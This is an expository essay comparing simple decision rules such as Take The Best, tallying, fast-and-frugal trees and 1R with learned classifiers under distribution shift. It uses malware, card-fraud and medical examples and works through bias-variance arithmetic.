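# Simple decision rules and learned classifiers under distribution shift

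## Classifiers, training data and distribution shift

A classifier is a procedure that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label a file "malicious" or "harmless", or a card payment "fraudulent" or "legitimate". An expert can write a classifier by hand, as a short list of questions or a count of warning signs. A computer can also learn one from thousands or millions of past cases with known categories. Psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have compared the two approaches for decades, and the short rule has sometimes predicted at least as well as the learned classifier. When and why this happens matters in practice to anyone who must build a detector from last year's threats and use it on new ones.

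Makers of malware detectors are constantly in this position. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) gathered about 3.2 million files that users had submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with some 70 antivirus products. They trained a detector on files from September 2023 to September 2024 and tested it on files that first appeared in the next twelve weeks. At a setting that raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless files, it caught 94.48% of the malicious ones. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested over a much longer period, using the same learning method (LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees) on Android apps from 2013 and 2014. Their detector missed under 2% of the malware from two months of that period that they had excluded from training, 50.5% of the malware from 2016 and 2017, and 64.1% of the malware from 2018 to 2025.

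The plainest model in the same study was a linear support vector machine, which gives every feature a weight and adds the weights up. Its performance declined no less than that of the more complex model, and it missed 55.6% and 69.9% of the malware in the two later periods. But this is a weak test of whether estimating less from the 2013 and 2014 data would reduce the decline, because the model had 4,561 features and so 4,561 weights to estimate. A simple rule, as the term is used here, has little to estimate because it uses only a few cues (observable features of a case) or combines its cues without fitted weights.

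### Fitting, held-out testing and overfitting

For example, a bank may want to detect fraudulent card payments. It records five cues for each payment: the amount, the hour, the kind of merchant, the distance from the customer's home, and whether the card was physically present. For last year's payments, the bank also knows the outcome, because customers have reported the frauds.

Fitting turns these records into a working classifier. As *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) describes it, analysts choose a family of functions, such as all weighted sums of the five cues, and a loss function, which measures how far a prediction lies from the known outcome. An optimisation method then searches the family for the function with the smallest loss on the past cases. Fitting a weighted sum of five cues means estimating six numbers, five weights and a constant. The EMBER2024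 detector has 500 trees with up to 64 end points each, so fitting it means estimating up to 32,000 output values as well as the places where the trees split.

A classifier can have a small loss on its training cases and still perform poorly on new ones. Suppose that three of last year's frauds were, by chance, petrol purchases of just under £40 at three in the morning. A flexible model can reduce its training loss by learning to flag exactly these payments, even though next week's petrol purchases at that hour are no more likely to be fraudulent than any others. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, calls this overfitting, meaning that the model fits the sample too closely at the expense of the distribution it came from.

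The usual protection is to hold some cases out of the training data and measure the model's accuracy on those. Coincidences like the petrol purchases will mostly be absent from the held-out cases, so a model that relies on them will be less accurate there than on its training data. Analysts normally choose the held-out cases at random, which gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new cases from the same source.

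### Recall, false-positive rate and AUROC

For a detector of rare harm, plain accuracy is a poor measure. Suppose the bank tests its classifier on 10,000 held-out payments, with these (invented) counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Accuracy is 98.8%, slightly below the 99% that a detector would achieve by never raising an alarm. Operators insist on low false-positive rates because even at 1%, more than half of the 179 alarms are false.

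Most learned classifiers produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold increases both recall and false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

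A classifier can have a high AUROC but low recall. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) explains that AUROC is an average that includes thresholds no operator would use. Suppose 30% of frauds score above every legitimate payment, and the other 70% score above 90% of legitimate payments and below the rest. AUROC is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate is only 30%. In the Android study, the LightGBM detector's average AUROC rose from 0.74 on apps from 2016–2017 to 0.78 on apps from 2018–2025, while its recall fell by more than 13 percentage points. Its false-positive rate stayed below 2% throughout, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the decline.

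### Covariate shift, concept shift and new categories

*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses "environment" for any condition that can change the character of the data, such as the period, the region, the population, the policy in force or the measuring device. Analysts fit a model in a training environment and use it in a target environment. Distribution shift is any difference between the data in the two environments. If X stands for the cues and Y for the outcome, P(X) describes how often each combination of cue values occurs, and P(Y | X) gives the chance of each outcome once the cue values are known.

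Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons of them. In the bank's case, customers might start to buy more online and late at night, which would change the mix of payments but not the risk of each type.

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, looked for this pattern in real card transactions. Ozechi used the earliest 60% as the training period and split the rest into four successive windows of 59,054 transactions each. In each window, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution from the training period. To test whether P(Y | X) had also changed, Ozechi trained a classifier to tell which period a transaction came from, once from the features alone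 and once from the features plus the fraud label. If the relation between features and fraud had changed, the label should have improved accuracy, but it made no detectable difference, with accuracy around 0.7 either way. A fraud classifier from the training period also did not get significantly worse in the later windows. This looks like covariate shift without concept shift. However, in samples this large even a trivial difference in distribution is statistically significant. And since only 3% to 4% of the transactions were fraudulent, the label could improve overall accuracy only slightly, so the test could have missed a change confined to the frauds.

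Under concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes: a payment with the same cue values now carries a different risk. Something like this happened in the United States when chip cards replaced magnetic strips. The Federal Reserve (2018) put the chip's share of in-person payment value at 3.2% in 2015 and 26.4% in 2016, and over the same year fraud with counterfeit cards fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion. Remote card fraud went up as in-person fraud went down, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*. For a detector fitted before the change, the cue "card physically present" would have come to mean something else. (These are totals in dollars, so they fit a change in the risk of a given kind of payment without proving it.)

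Concept shift can be hard to notice. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who change how they commit fraud while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate transactions. P(X) then stays the same, so a bank that monitors only its incoming payments can't detect the change until frauds are confirmed. According to *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), researchers on card fraud have mostly diagnosed drift after the error rate had already risen.

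A new category is a kind of case with no examples in the training data. When the cases are harmful, it is an unseen threat. For example, in authorised push payment fraud, criminals manipulate victims into making the payment themselves, so the customer and the device are both genuine. The training data for a detector of stolen-card use contains no examples of this. UK Finance (2026), the British banking trade body, tracks these scams separately and reports that losses from them rose 19%, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell 5%.

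A new category such as push-payment fraud formally counts as concept shift, because the cue values look like those of an ordinary transfer and the chance of fraud given those values has gone up. But no amount of work on the old cases would have revealed the change. Threats that look like nothing in the training data don't fit even the formal definition. P(Y | X) has no definite value in the training environment for cue values that never occurred there, so there is no baseline for measuring a change. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes this point in general terms and proposes a substitute measure. The common taxonomy, as *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) presents it, has a residual class of "other shift" for whatever is neither covariate nor concept shift in a strict sense.

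Real data mix the three kinds of shift. The twelve test weeks of EMBER2024 contained new versions of old malware and 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training year. Joyce and colleagues conclude that their detector performed well on the new versions and clearly worse on the new families. They report an area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when many alarms are false, of 0.8992 for the new families and 0.9971 for the whole test set. Part of that gap arises because malware made up half of the whole test set but under 1% of the files used to score the new families, and rarity alone lowers this measure for any detector.

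### Why a random split tests none of these shifts

Randomly splitting one year of payments produces a training set and a test set with the same mix of payments, up to chance, and the same relation between cues and fraud. Any category with more than a handful of cases appears in both. The split therefore removes every kind of shift between the training and test data. Hand cites a remark by Hoadley about the test sample, which is supposed to represent the future: "it is usually a random sample of the current population". Inferring accuracy in use from test accuracy assumes that the development and deployment data come from the same distribution, which Hullman and colleagues list among the assumptions that fail in practice.

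Classifiers can perform much worse on data from a later period. In *Better Call Graphs* (2025), several methods for classifying Android malware average 74.93% accuracy under a random split and 56.36% when the training apps are older than the test apps. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), a fraud model's AUROC falls from 0.977 on validation data to 0.853 on data from a later period.

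Splitting the data by date can also overstate how well a classifier will handle new kinds of data. Zaro tested four learned detectors of network attacks on traffic recorded over five days. Under a random split, all four caught at least 99.9% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of about 1%. Zaro also trained three of them on the earliest 70% of each attack family and tested them on the latest 30%, and they still caught between 96.2% and 99.8%. Then Zaro removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data and measured how much of that family the detectors caught. Average recall at the same threshold setting fell to 76.2% for the best detector and to 40.2%, 25.8% and 22.8% for the others.

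Five days are too short for much to change, and if every family appears on both sides of a split by date, the test set contains no unseen threat. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives the general rule that a single snapshot cannot show drift, however it is split.

### The scarcity claim and the change claim

People who defend simple rules often conflate two claims about why these rules can outperform learned classifiers. One is that data are scarce (the scarcity claim), and the other is that the world changes (the change claim).

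When data are scarce, a simple rule can outperform learned weights even without distribution shift. For example, a small bank that fits weights to 40 confirmed frauds would get different weights from another 40 in the same year. If the weights vary by more than the cues really differ in importance, the bank does better to weight every cue equally. Lin and colleagues trace this result to work on equal weights from the 1970s, but add that it does not by itself show that linear models do better in unseen environments. As the number of past cases grows, the errors in the weights shrink, and so does the simple rule's advantage.

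The change claim holds even with unlimited data. With enough payments, a large bank could know exactly how cues related to fraud in the training year, including every exception and interaction. If some of those details belong only to that year, a model that includes them will make errors the next year. Lin and colleagues prove a version of this for two idealised predictors without estimation error. One contains the full pattern of the training environment, and the other contains only the linear part that both environments share. The restricted predictor has the lower squared error in the target environment if the rest of the pattern carries over too weakly. Hand had already pointed out that this is different from overfitting, because the model may describe its training distribution accurately and still fail when applied to a different one.

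The effects of scarce training data and a changed environment can add up, and a comparison that involves both cannot separate them. They need different remedies, since more cases from the same year help with scarcity but not with change. If the simple rule wins under a random split, that supports only the claim about scarcity.

Hand's own example comes closer to isolating change. He had records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a large British bank between 1993 and 1997. He fitted a classification tree and a linear rule to every other customer among the first 5,000, then applied both, unaltered, to alternate customers up to the 60,000th. The linear rule had fitted weights, so it was simpler than the tree but not simple in the strict sense. Since neither model changed, a shift in their relative performance over time must come from the customers. The tree was better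 at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank would have been serving roughly that customer by the time it could have fitted the tree, because it has to wait two years to learn how a two-year loan turned out. Hand does not claim that the linear rule overtook the tree.

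## Simple decision rules and what makes them simple

Simple rules in the strict sense use less information from the sample than Hand's linear rule for loans. Some need only a ranking of the cues, and others need only the direction in which each cue points. Four well-known examples are Take The Best, tallying, the fast-and-frugal tree and 1R, a classifier that uses a single cue.

### Four procedures

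Take The Best compares two cases, for example to decide which of two payments is more likely to be fraudulent. Raab and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The power of simplicity*, divide it into three steps. The user checks the cues in descending order of validity, stops at the first cue that differs between the two cases, and chooses the case that this cue favours. If no cue differs, the user guesses. A cue's validity is R / (R + W), where R is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the right case and W is the number in which it points to the wrong one. Pairs with the same cue value don't count. An analyst who builds the rule from data must therefore estimate the direction of each cue (whether a late hour points towards fraud or away from it) and the order of the cues. The rule has no weights to estimate and ignores any dependence between cues.

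Tallying gives every cue the same weight. In fraud detection, for example, the user counts the cues that point to fraud and raises an alarm if the count reaches a cut-off, such as a majority of the cues. Keller and Katsikopoulos, in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, describe tallying as a linear model with every weight set to 1. Data can show whether a cue points toward or away from fraud, but common sense is often enough to decide this. In that case, with a fixed set of cues and a majority cut-off, the analyst has nothing to estimate.

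A fast-and-frugal tree is a sequence of yes/no questions, each about one cue. For every question except the last, one answer leads to an immediate decision (an exit) and the other leads to the next question. Both answers to the last question are exits, so a tree with m cues has m + 1 exits. *FFTrees* (Phillips, Neth and colleagues, 2017) lists the choices an analyst has to make: which cues to use, a cut-off for each numeric cue, the order of the cues, and which answer to each question is the exit.

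How much of this comes from the data depends on the construction method. One method, called max, sets the cut-off for each numeric cue at its median, which requires no knowledge of the outcomes. For each cue, it then computes the share of "yes" cases that are positive and the share of "no" cases that are negative. It ranks the cues by the larger of these two proportions and puts each cue's exit on the side with the larger proportion. Another method, ifan, by default tries 20 cut-offs for each numeric cue, keeps the four cues that perform best on their own, builds trees with every possible arrangement of exits, and selects the tree that performs best on the training data. Two trees with the same number of questions can therefore depend on the training data to very different degrees. *Active learning with human heuristics* takes an intermediate approach, searching over arrangements of exits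 as ifan does but using median cut-offs and at most three cues.

*Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) introduced 1R, a program that classifies cases by a single cue. For every cue, 1R counts how often each category occurs with each value and assigns each value to its most frequent category. It treats missing as a separate value. It then keeps the cue whose assignments make the fewest errors on the training data, breaking ties at random.

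Before 1R can use a numeric cue, it has to divide the cue's values into intervals. If the intervals are narrow enough, each will contain cases of only one category, and the rule will overfit. To prevent this, 1R requires every interval except the last to contain more than a set number of cases of one category. Holte fixed this number beforehand at six for 14 of his 16 datasets and three for the two smallest.

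| Rule | Estimated from data | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Take The Best | Direction and order of the cues | The first cue that differs decides |
| Tallying | Direction of each cue, unless already known | Equal weights, and usually the cut-off |
| Fast-and-frugal tree | Choice and order of cues, exits, and often cut-offs | An exit at every question |
| 1R | The cue, its intervals, and a category for each value | One cue, and a minimum size for intervals |

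### A worked example

Suppose the bank has only eight payments with known outcomes, and three cues for each of them (all invented):

| Payment | At night | Large amount | Far from home | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | fraud |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | fraud |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | fraud |
| 4 | yes | no | no | legitimate |
| 5 | no | yes | no | legitimate |
| 6 | no | no | no | legitimate |
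| 7 | no | no | no | legitimate |
| 8 | yes | no | no | legitimate |

Pairing each fraud with each legitimate payment gives 15 pairs. "Far from home" differs between the two payments in 10 pairs and correctly identifies the fraud in all 10, so its validity is 1.00. "Large amount" differs in 9 pairs and is right in 8 (0.89), and "at night" differs in 8 and is right in 6 (0.75). Take The Best would check distance first, then the amount, then the hour.

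The max method gives the same order. Both payments far from home were fraudulent (2/2), and five of the six others were legitimate (5/6). The corresponding proportions are 2/3 and 4/5 for a large amount, and 2/4 and 3/4 for a payment at night. The larger proportion in each pair sets the order, and it is 1.00 for distance, 0.80 for the amount and 0.75 for the hour. Distance therefore comes first, with an exit to "fraud" on a yes. The amount comes second, with an exit to "legitimate" on a no. The hour comes last, and a yes means fraud while a no means legitimate.

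This tree classifies all eight payments correctly. Tallying does too, if the bank raises an alarm when at least two of the three cues point to fraud.

Suppose a ninth payment is made far from home, for a small amount, in the daytime. The tree classifies it as fraud at the first question, while tallying classifies it as legitimate because only one of the three cues is present. Like the tree, 1R would classify it as fraud, because it would choose distance, which makes only one error on the eight payments. Take The Best and tallying disagree in the same way about whether the ninth payment or payment 3 is more suspicious. Take The Best picks the ninth because of the distance, and tallying picks payment 3 because it has two warning signs. The eight known payments can't show which rule is right, since none of them has the ninth payment's combination of cues.

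The example also shows how much the tree depends on its sample, because changing one of the eight records can reverse its answer. Suppose payment 4 had also been far from home. Then two of the three distant payments would be frauds and four of the five others legitimate. Distance would tie with the amount at 0.80, and its exit would move from "yes, fraud" to "no, legitimate". The tree would then classify the ninth payment as legitimate, whichever of the tied cues came first. Tallying would still give its original answer, because it uses only the direction of each cue, and a payment far from home would still be more suspicious than one nearby.

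### Non-compensatory cues

The two rules disagree about the ninth payment because they differ in whether several weak cues can outvote a strong one. A cue is non-compensatory if all lower-ranked cues together cannot outvote it. In a weighted sum with positive weights w₁, w₂, …, wₘ in order of rank, this means that

wₖ > wₖ₊₁ + wₖ₊₂ + … + wₘ

for the cue at rank k. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 satisfy the condition at every rank. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 don't, and neither do 3, 2 and 2, because the second and third cues together outweigh the first. Keller and Katsikopoulos put tallying at one extreme, where any cue can make up for any other, and rules like Take The Best at the opposite extreme.

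If the bank scores two payments with weights of 4, 2 and 1 and picks the higher total, it will always make the same choice as Take The Best. It would also make the same choice with weights of 100, 10 and 1. Take The Best can do without fitted weights because only the order of the cues matters once every cue is non-compensatory.

In a fast-and-frugal tree, only the answer with the exit is immune from being outvoted. "Far from home" settles the matter in the bank's first tree, but "not far from home" leaves it open, and a large payment at night will still count as fraud. Phillips and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 65-year-old woman who may have heart disease. Their three-question tree classifies her as low-risk at the second question, because of the type of her chest pain, and so never reaches the third, an X-ray measure that would have counted against her. A logistic regression,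 which adds up weighted cues and converts the sum to a probability, puts her risk at 70.7%. (The regression also uses her sex and blood pressure and leaves out the tree's first cue, so the example doesn't isolate the way of combining cues.)

A non-compensatory procedure isn't necessarily simple. An ordinary decision tree can have dozens of questions, but Phillips and colleagues class it as non-compensatory too, because nothing further down the tree can change a decision it has already reached.

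### How exits trade misses against false alarms

Keep the bank's cues in the order distance, amount, hour. Each question except the last can have its exit on either of two sides, so m cues in a fixed order allow 2^(m−1) trees. For three cues that makes four trees, with these errors on the eight payments:

| Exit at question 1 | Exit at question 2 | Frauds missed (of 3) | False alarms (of 5) | Equivalent cut-off |
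|---|---|---|---|---|
| far: fraud | large: fraud | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| far: fraud | not large: legitimate | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| not far: legitimate | large: fraud | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| not far: legitimate | not large: legitimate | 3 | 0 | 7 |

The first tree raises an alarm if any of the three cues is present, so it misses few frauds but raises many false alarms. The last tree requires all three cues and catches none of the frauds. If each payment gets 4 points for distance, 2 for a large amount and 1 for the hour, the four trees are equivalent to raising an alarm at a score of at least 1, 3, 5 or 7, as the right-hand column shows. Choosing the exits therefore has the same effect as setting a threshold on a score. The first and last trees are also equivalent to tallying the cues, with cut-offs of one and three respectively.

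Which tree is best depends on how serious each of the two errors is. Phillips and colleagues use the example of airport screening, where a false alarm might mean 30 minutes spent searching a bag and a miss might lead to deaths. They choose between trees by weighted accuracy, w × recall + (1 − w) × (1 − false-positive rate), where w is the weight given to recall. The first and third trees in the table use the same cues in the same order, but the third is better when w = 0.5, at 0.83 against 0.70, and the first is better when w = 0.9, at 0.94 against 0.70.

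The best-known fast-and-frugal tree has the exits of the second row. Lee Green and David Mehr, two researchers at the University of Michigan, designed it for doctors who had to decide whether a patient with chest pain should go to the coronary care unit or to a regular nursing bed. According to Raab and Gigerenzer, doctors at a Michigan hospital were sending about 90% of these patients to the unit, partly for fear of lawsuits, though only about 25% needed it. The tree asks up to three questions:

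1. Does the electrocardiogram show a particular anomaly, a change in the "ST segment"? If yes, the patient goes to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the chief complaint? If no, the patient goes to a regular bed.
3. If so, is any other factor present, such as an earlier heart attack or the use of nitroglycerin for chest pain? If yes, the patient goes to the coronary care unit, and otherwise to a regular bed.

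The tree has four exits, while a full tree with all three questions for every patient would have 2³ = 8. Moving a single exit would change the tree's effect on the hospital. If a yes to the second question sent patients straight to the unit, everyone with chest pain as the chief complaint would go there, and the unit would fill up again. If a no to the first question sent patients to a regular bed, the tree would miss every patient whose heart problem doesn't show in the ST segment.

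The third question covers several factors, and any one of them is enough for a yes, so it is a small tally with a cut-off of one. This makes the tree a borderline case under the stricter definition in Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, where a fast-and-frugal tree has only a few cues, checks each cue once and never checks several together.

### Rules from data and rules from experts

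An analyst can derive any of the four rules from labelled cases, as in the bank example. *Translating predictive models into clinical practice* (2026) does this with trees that predict delirium after surgery from routine patient records. It compares several candidate trees and favours those with fewer cues where performance is similar.

The other source is expert task analysis, a systematic study of what people doing the job need to find out and in what order. Keller and Katsikopoulos point out that a fast-and-frugal tree doesn't require statistical data, and they built one for military checkpoints by combining task analysis with expert knowledge. Keller and colleagues give another example, the triage procedure that the New York City Fire Department used on the morning of September 11, 2001. Responders first check whether a victim can walk, and immediately classify anyone who can as not needing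 urgent help.

An expert can write a rule without using the sample at hand, so accidents in that sample can't distort it. But experts learn from past cases, which come from a particular place and period. The heart-disease tree shows how hard it can be to separate expertise from data. Keller and Katsikopoulos attribute the tree to Green and Mehr's medical expertise. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997) reports a trial of probability charts based on a logistic regression, not of the tree. Doctors in training had the charts in alternate weeks, which made no difference to how many patients they sent to the unit (odds ratio 1.046, where 1 means no effect). Their admissions had already dropped sharply at least six months earlier, after a talk that explained the instrument (odds ratio 0.165). Green and Mehr suggest that the doctors had learned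 which clinical factors to look at. If so, part of the doctors' expertise by then came from a fitted model.

### Four meanings of "simple"

People call a rule simple because it uses few cues, has few parameters, is easy to understand, or requires little estimation. These properties often occur together, but none guarantees the others.

A rule that uses only one cue can still estimate many values from the training data. In Holte's example, a medical dataset includes each patient's name. A 1R rule based on the name learns a separate answer for each patient, so it classifies every training case correctly but is useless for new patients. Holte had to delete such cues by hand from two of his datasets.

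"Few cues" is also ambiguous, because a rule may contain many cues but check only a few for any one case. On Holte's 16 datasets, the trees from C4, a standard tree-learning program, had an average maximum depth of 6.6 questions but checked an average of 2.3 cues per case. A doctor in a hurry cares about the average number of cues per case, but overfitting depends on the whole tree, because the program had to learn every question in it, including those that few cases reach.

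The number of parameters can also mislead. A tally of 20 cues has 20 weights, but all of them are set to 1 rather than estimated from data. The designer's assumptions about combinations of cues matter far more. Twenty yes/no cues can occur in 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and a model that treats each combination separately needs an estimate for every one. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* notes that if the cues are independent within each category, it is enough to know how well each cue predicts by itself. That leaves about 20 quantities, or 40 if the analyst estimates two proportions per cue. However, a model that assumes this independence misses cues that are informative only in combination, a weakness that Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten (1995) tried to remedy for 1R in *The development of Holte's 1R Classifier*.

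Ease of understanding is a benefit, but it can't explain why a rule predicts well. Keller and colleagues compared a fast-and-frugal tree, a full tree and a risk table for deciding whether an approaching vehicle was hostile. All three used the same three cues and gave the same answer for each of the eight possible combinations. Participants learned the fast-and-frugal tree faster, applied it more accurately under time pressure and remembered it better in a surprise test. But a computer would make the same errors with all three, however much the environment changed. Understanding could still help indirectly, by letting people repair a rule. Raab and Gigerenzer say that physicians can easily adapt the heart-disease tree to new patient populations because they understand its structure.

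The scarcity claim requires only that a rule need few estimates from the sample, or only rough ones, however many cues it uses. The change claim requires instead that the rule leaves out the patterns that change and keeps the ones that last. None of the four kinds of simplicity ensures this. A one-cue rule based on whether the card was physically present would have been simple in all four senses and could still have failed when chip cards came in.

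### Hard cases

A list of 5,000 banned words that raises an alarm on any single match works like a very long fast-and-frugal tree with all its early exits on the alarm side. Every entry is non-compensatory, since no number of innocent words can cancel a match. The list has too many cues for anyone to memorise, but anyone can see why it flagged a particular message. Whether it counts as a simple rule depends on where the entries came from. If experts wrote them down, there was nothing to estimate. If a program selected the words that were more common in harmful training messages, it made a separate estimate for every word in the vocabulary, and some entries will be there by chance. In either case, a longer list raises more false alarms. If each entry appears in one harmless message in 100,000, independently of the others, the whole list flags about 5% of harmless messages.

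A linear model with 10,000 inputs has a simple form, because it only multiplies and adds, but like the linear Android detector, it has far too many fitted weights to be a simple rule. It would be a simple rule, even with 10,000 cues, if the designer used prior knowledge to set every weight to +1 or −1. If the signs are learned from data, the model falls in between. It has 10,000 signs to estimate, but each estimate can only be right or wrong, and in a small sample many of the estimates for weak cues will be wrong.

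A heavily regularised neural network is the reverse case. Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, so fitting moves a weight far from zero only when this greatly improves the fit to the training data. With a heavy enough penalty, a network with a million weights may make almost the same predictions whichever sample the analyst uses. It has many cues and parameters and is hard to understand, so it isn't a simple rule as defined here, but the scarcity claim still applies to it. Simple rules and regularisation both limit what the sample can determine. Neither ensures that the remaining patterns will survive a change of environment, since a penalty keeps whatever was strongest in the training data.

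Finally, suppose the bank flags every payment that a neural network scores above 0.8. This rule has only one cue and one cut-off, and 1R could have produced it, but the cue is the output of a fitted model. A count of the rule's estimated parameters must therefore start from the raw observations and include all the weights in the network. If another company fitted the network on millions of earlier payments, the bank's own few examples of fraud determine only the cut-off, and their scarcity is a problem only for that estimate. A change in how criminals operate could still make the score worthless.

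The same question arises for cues that people supply. Green and Mehr's tree combines its cues in a simple way, but its first cue is whether a physician reports a change in the ST segment, and physicians learn to read electrocardiograms from a large number of examples.

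## Why estimating less can help when data are scarce

Changing one of the bank's eight payment records reversed the fast-and-frugal tree's prediction about the ninth payment but did not change tallying's prediction. Statisticians use the term "variance" for this sensitivity to the sample. A procedure that estimates little usually has low variance, but it may have more bias. Bias is error that comes from the procedure's built-in restrictions, and more data doesn't remove it. The scarcity claim is that when the sample is small, estimating less can reduce the error from variance by more than it increases the error from bias.

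### Splitting the error into bias, variance and noise

Suppose that a quantity y, such as the loss on a payment, depends on the cues x as y = f(x) + ε. Here f is the true pattern, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², the part of y that the cues can't predict. An analyst fits a predictor g to a training sample. Another sample of the same size would have produced a different g, so let ḡ(x) be the average prediction for a case x over all such samples. The error on a new case is then

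y − g(x) = ε + [f(x) − ḡ(x)] + [ḡ(x) − g(x)].

Now square both sides and average over training samples and noise. The products of different terms drop out, because the noise in a new case is independent of the training sample and averages zero, and the last bracket averages zero by the definition of ḡ. This leaves

expected squared error = σ² + [f(x) − ḡ(x)]² + average of [g(x) − ḡ(x)]²,

or noise plus squared bias plus variance. No procedure can reduce the noise, so a comparison between procedures depends on the other two terms, which together make up the excess error.

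Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate the trade-off with temperatures. They assumed that the true temperature curve over a year was a cubic, drew samples of 30 noisy observations, and fitted polynomials of increasing degree. Straight lines and quadratics were biased because they can't follow a cubic. Polynomials of degree 3 or higher had no bias, but their prediction error grew with each degree because the more flexible curves also followed the noise. A quadratic predicted better than a polynomial of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 polynomial can reproduce the true curve.

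They explain the success of simple rules in the same way. Take The Best ignores how cues depend on each other, and they attribute its advantage to "betting on lower variance, not lower bias". They expect this to work when observations are few or noisy, because variance is then the larger part of the error.

The three-part sum holds exactly for squared errors in numerical predictions, but not for errors in yes/no decisions. In those decisions, variance matters only when it moves a prediction across the threshold, and it can help if the average prediction is on the wrong side.

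### A worked example with five cues

In this example, five uncorrelated cues are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their true weights are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the noise variance is 1. An analyst has n training cases and knows the prediction needs no constant term.

Linear regression estimates all five weights without bias, and its expected excess error is 5/(n − 6), or 1/(n − 6) per weight. The divisor is smaller than n because the cues in a small sample are correlated by chance, which makes their separate effects harder to tell apart.

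The alternative is to add up the cues with equal weights and estimate only a common scale. The best scale is the average of the true weights, 0.3. The true weights differ from it by 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2, so the squared bias is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.10. Estimating the scale adds a variance of 1.10/(n − 2). The numerator is 1.10 because the part of the pattern that equal weights can't represent acts as extra noise. The expected excess error is therefore 0.10 + 1.10/(n − 2).

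| Training cases | Regression | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.357 | 0.161 |
| 46 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.111 |

With 20 cases, regression has more than twice the excess error of equal weights. Their excess errors are equal at 46 cases, and at 100 regression has less than half the excess error of equal weights. With more data, regression's excess error approaches zero, while that of equal weights never falls below 0.10.

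The differences look smaller once the noise is included. With 20 cases, total error is 1.36 for regression and 1.16 for the simpler rule. With 100, it is 1.05 and 1.11. But in very small samples, regression can do worse than ignoring the cues altogether. Always predicting zero gives an excess error of 0.55, the sum of the squared weights, and regression exceeds this with 15 cases or fewer.

The same algebra gives the crossover point for any number of uncorrelated normal cues. With k cues, a noise variance of σ² and a squared bias of B, regression draws level at

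n = k + 1 + (k − 1)σ²/B.

In the example, the crossover is at 6 + 4/0.10 = 46 cases. With four times the noise variance, it would be at 166. It comes much earlier if the true weights are very unequal. If one cue has a weight of 1.1 and the others have 0.1 each, the sum is still 1.5, but the squared bias of equal weights is 0.80 and regression matches them at 11 cases. A rule that used only the strongest cue would do much better, because leaving out the other four adds a squared bias of only 0.04. It would outperform regression up to 106 cases, provided that the analyst knew in advance which cue to use.

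Which simple rule suits a small sample therefore depends on how unequal the cues are. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues credit Hogarth and Karelaia with the finding that, for simple rules in general, Take The Best tends to do well when the cues' validities vary widely, and equal weighting when they are similar.

### The origins of unit weighting

Psychologists made the case for equal weights in the 1970s. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* distinguishes proper linear models, whose weights are chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible, from improper ones, whose weights are set in some other way. One of his examples of an improper model predicts whether a couple is happy from how often they have sex minus how often they argue, which requires no estimated weights. Harford (2026) reports in *The surprising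 power of simple predictions* that 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued.

Gigerenzer and Brighton recount that when Dawes presented such results at conferences, distinguished members of the audience told him they were "impossible". The early comparisons also had a flaw, which later studies corrected. Researchers fitted regression on one half of the data and tested it on the other, but they did not test tallying this way.

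Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) asked when equal weights would do better than regression. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton's summary, equal weights did well when the cues explained at most half of the variation in the outcome, there were no more than ten cases per cue, and the cues were correlated with each other. The worked example fits the first two conditions. Its cues explain 0.55/1.55, or 35%, of the variation, and the crossover comes at 46 cases, or about nine per cue.

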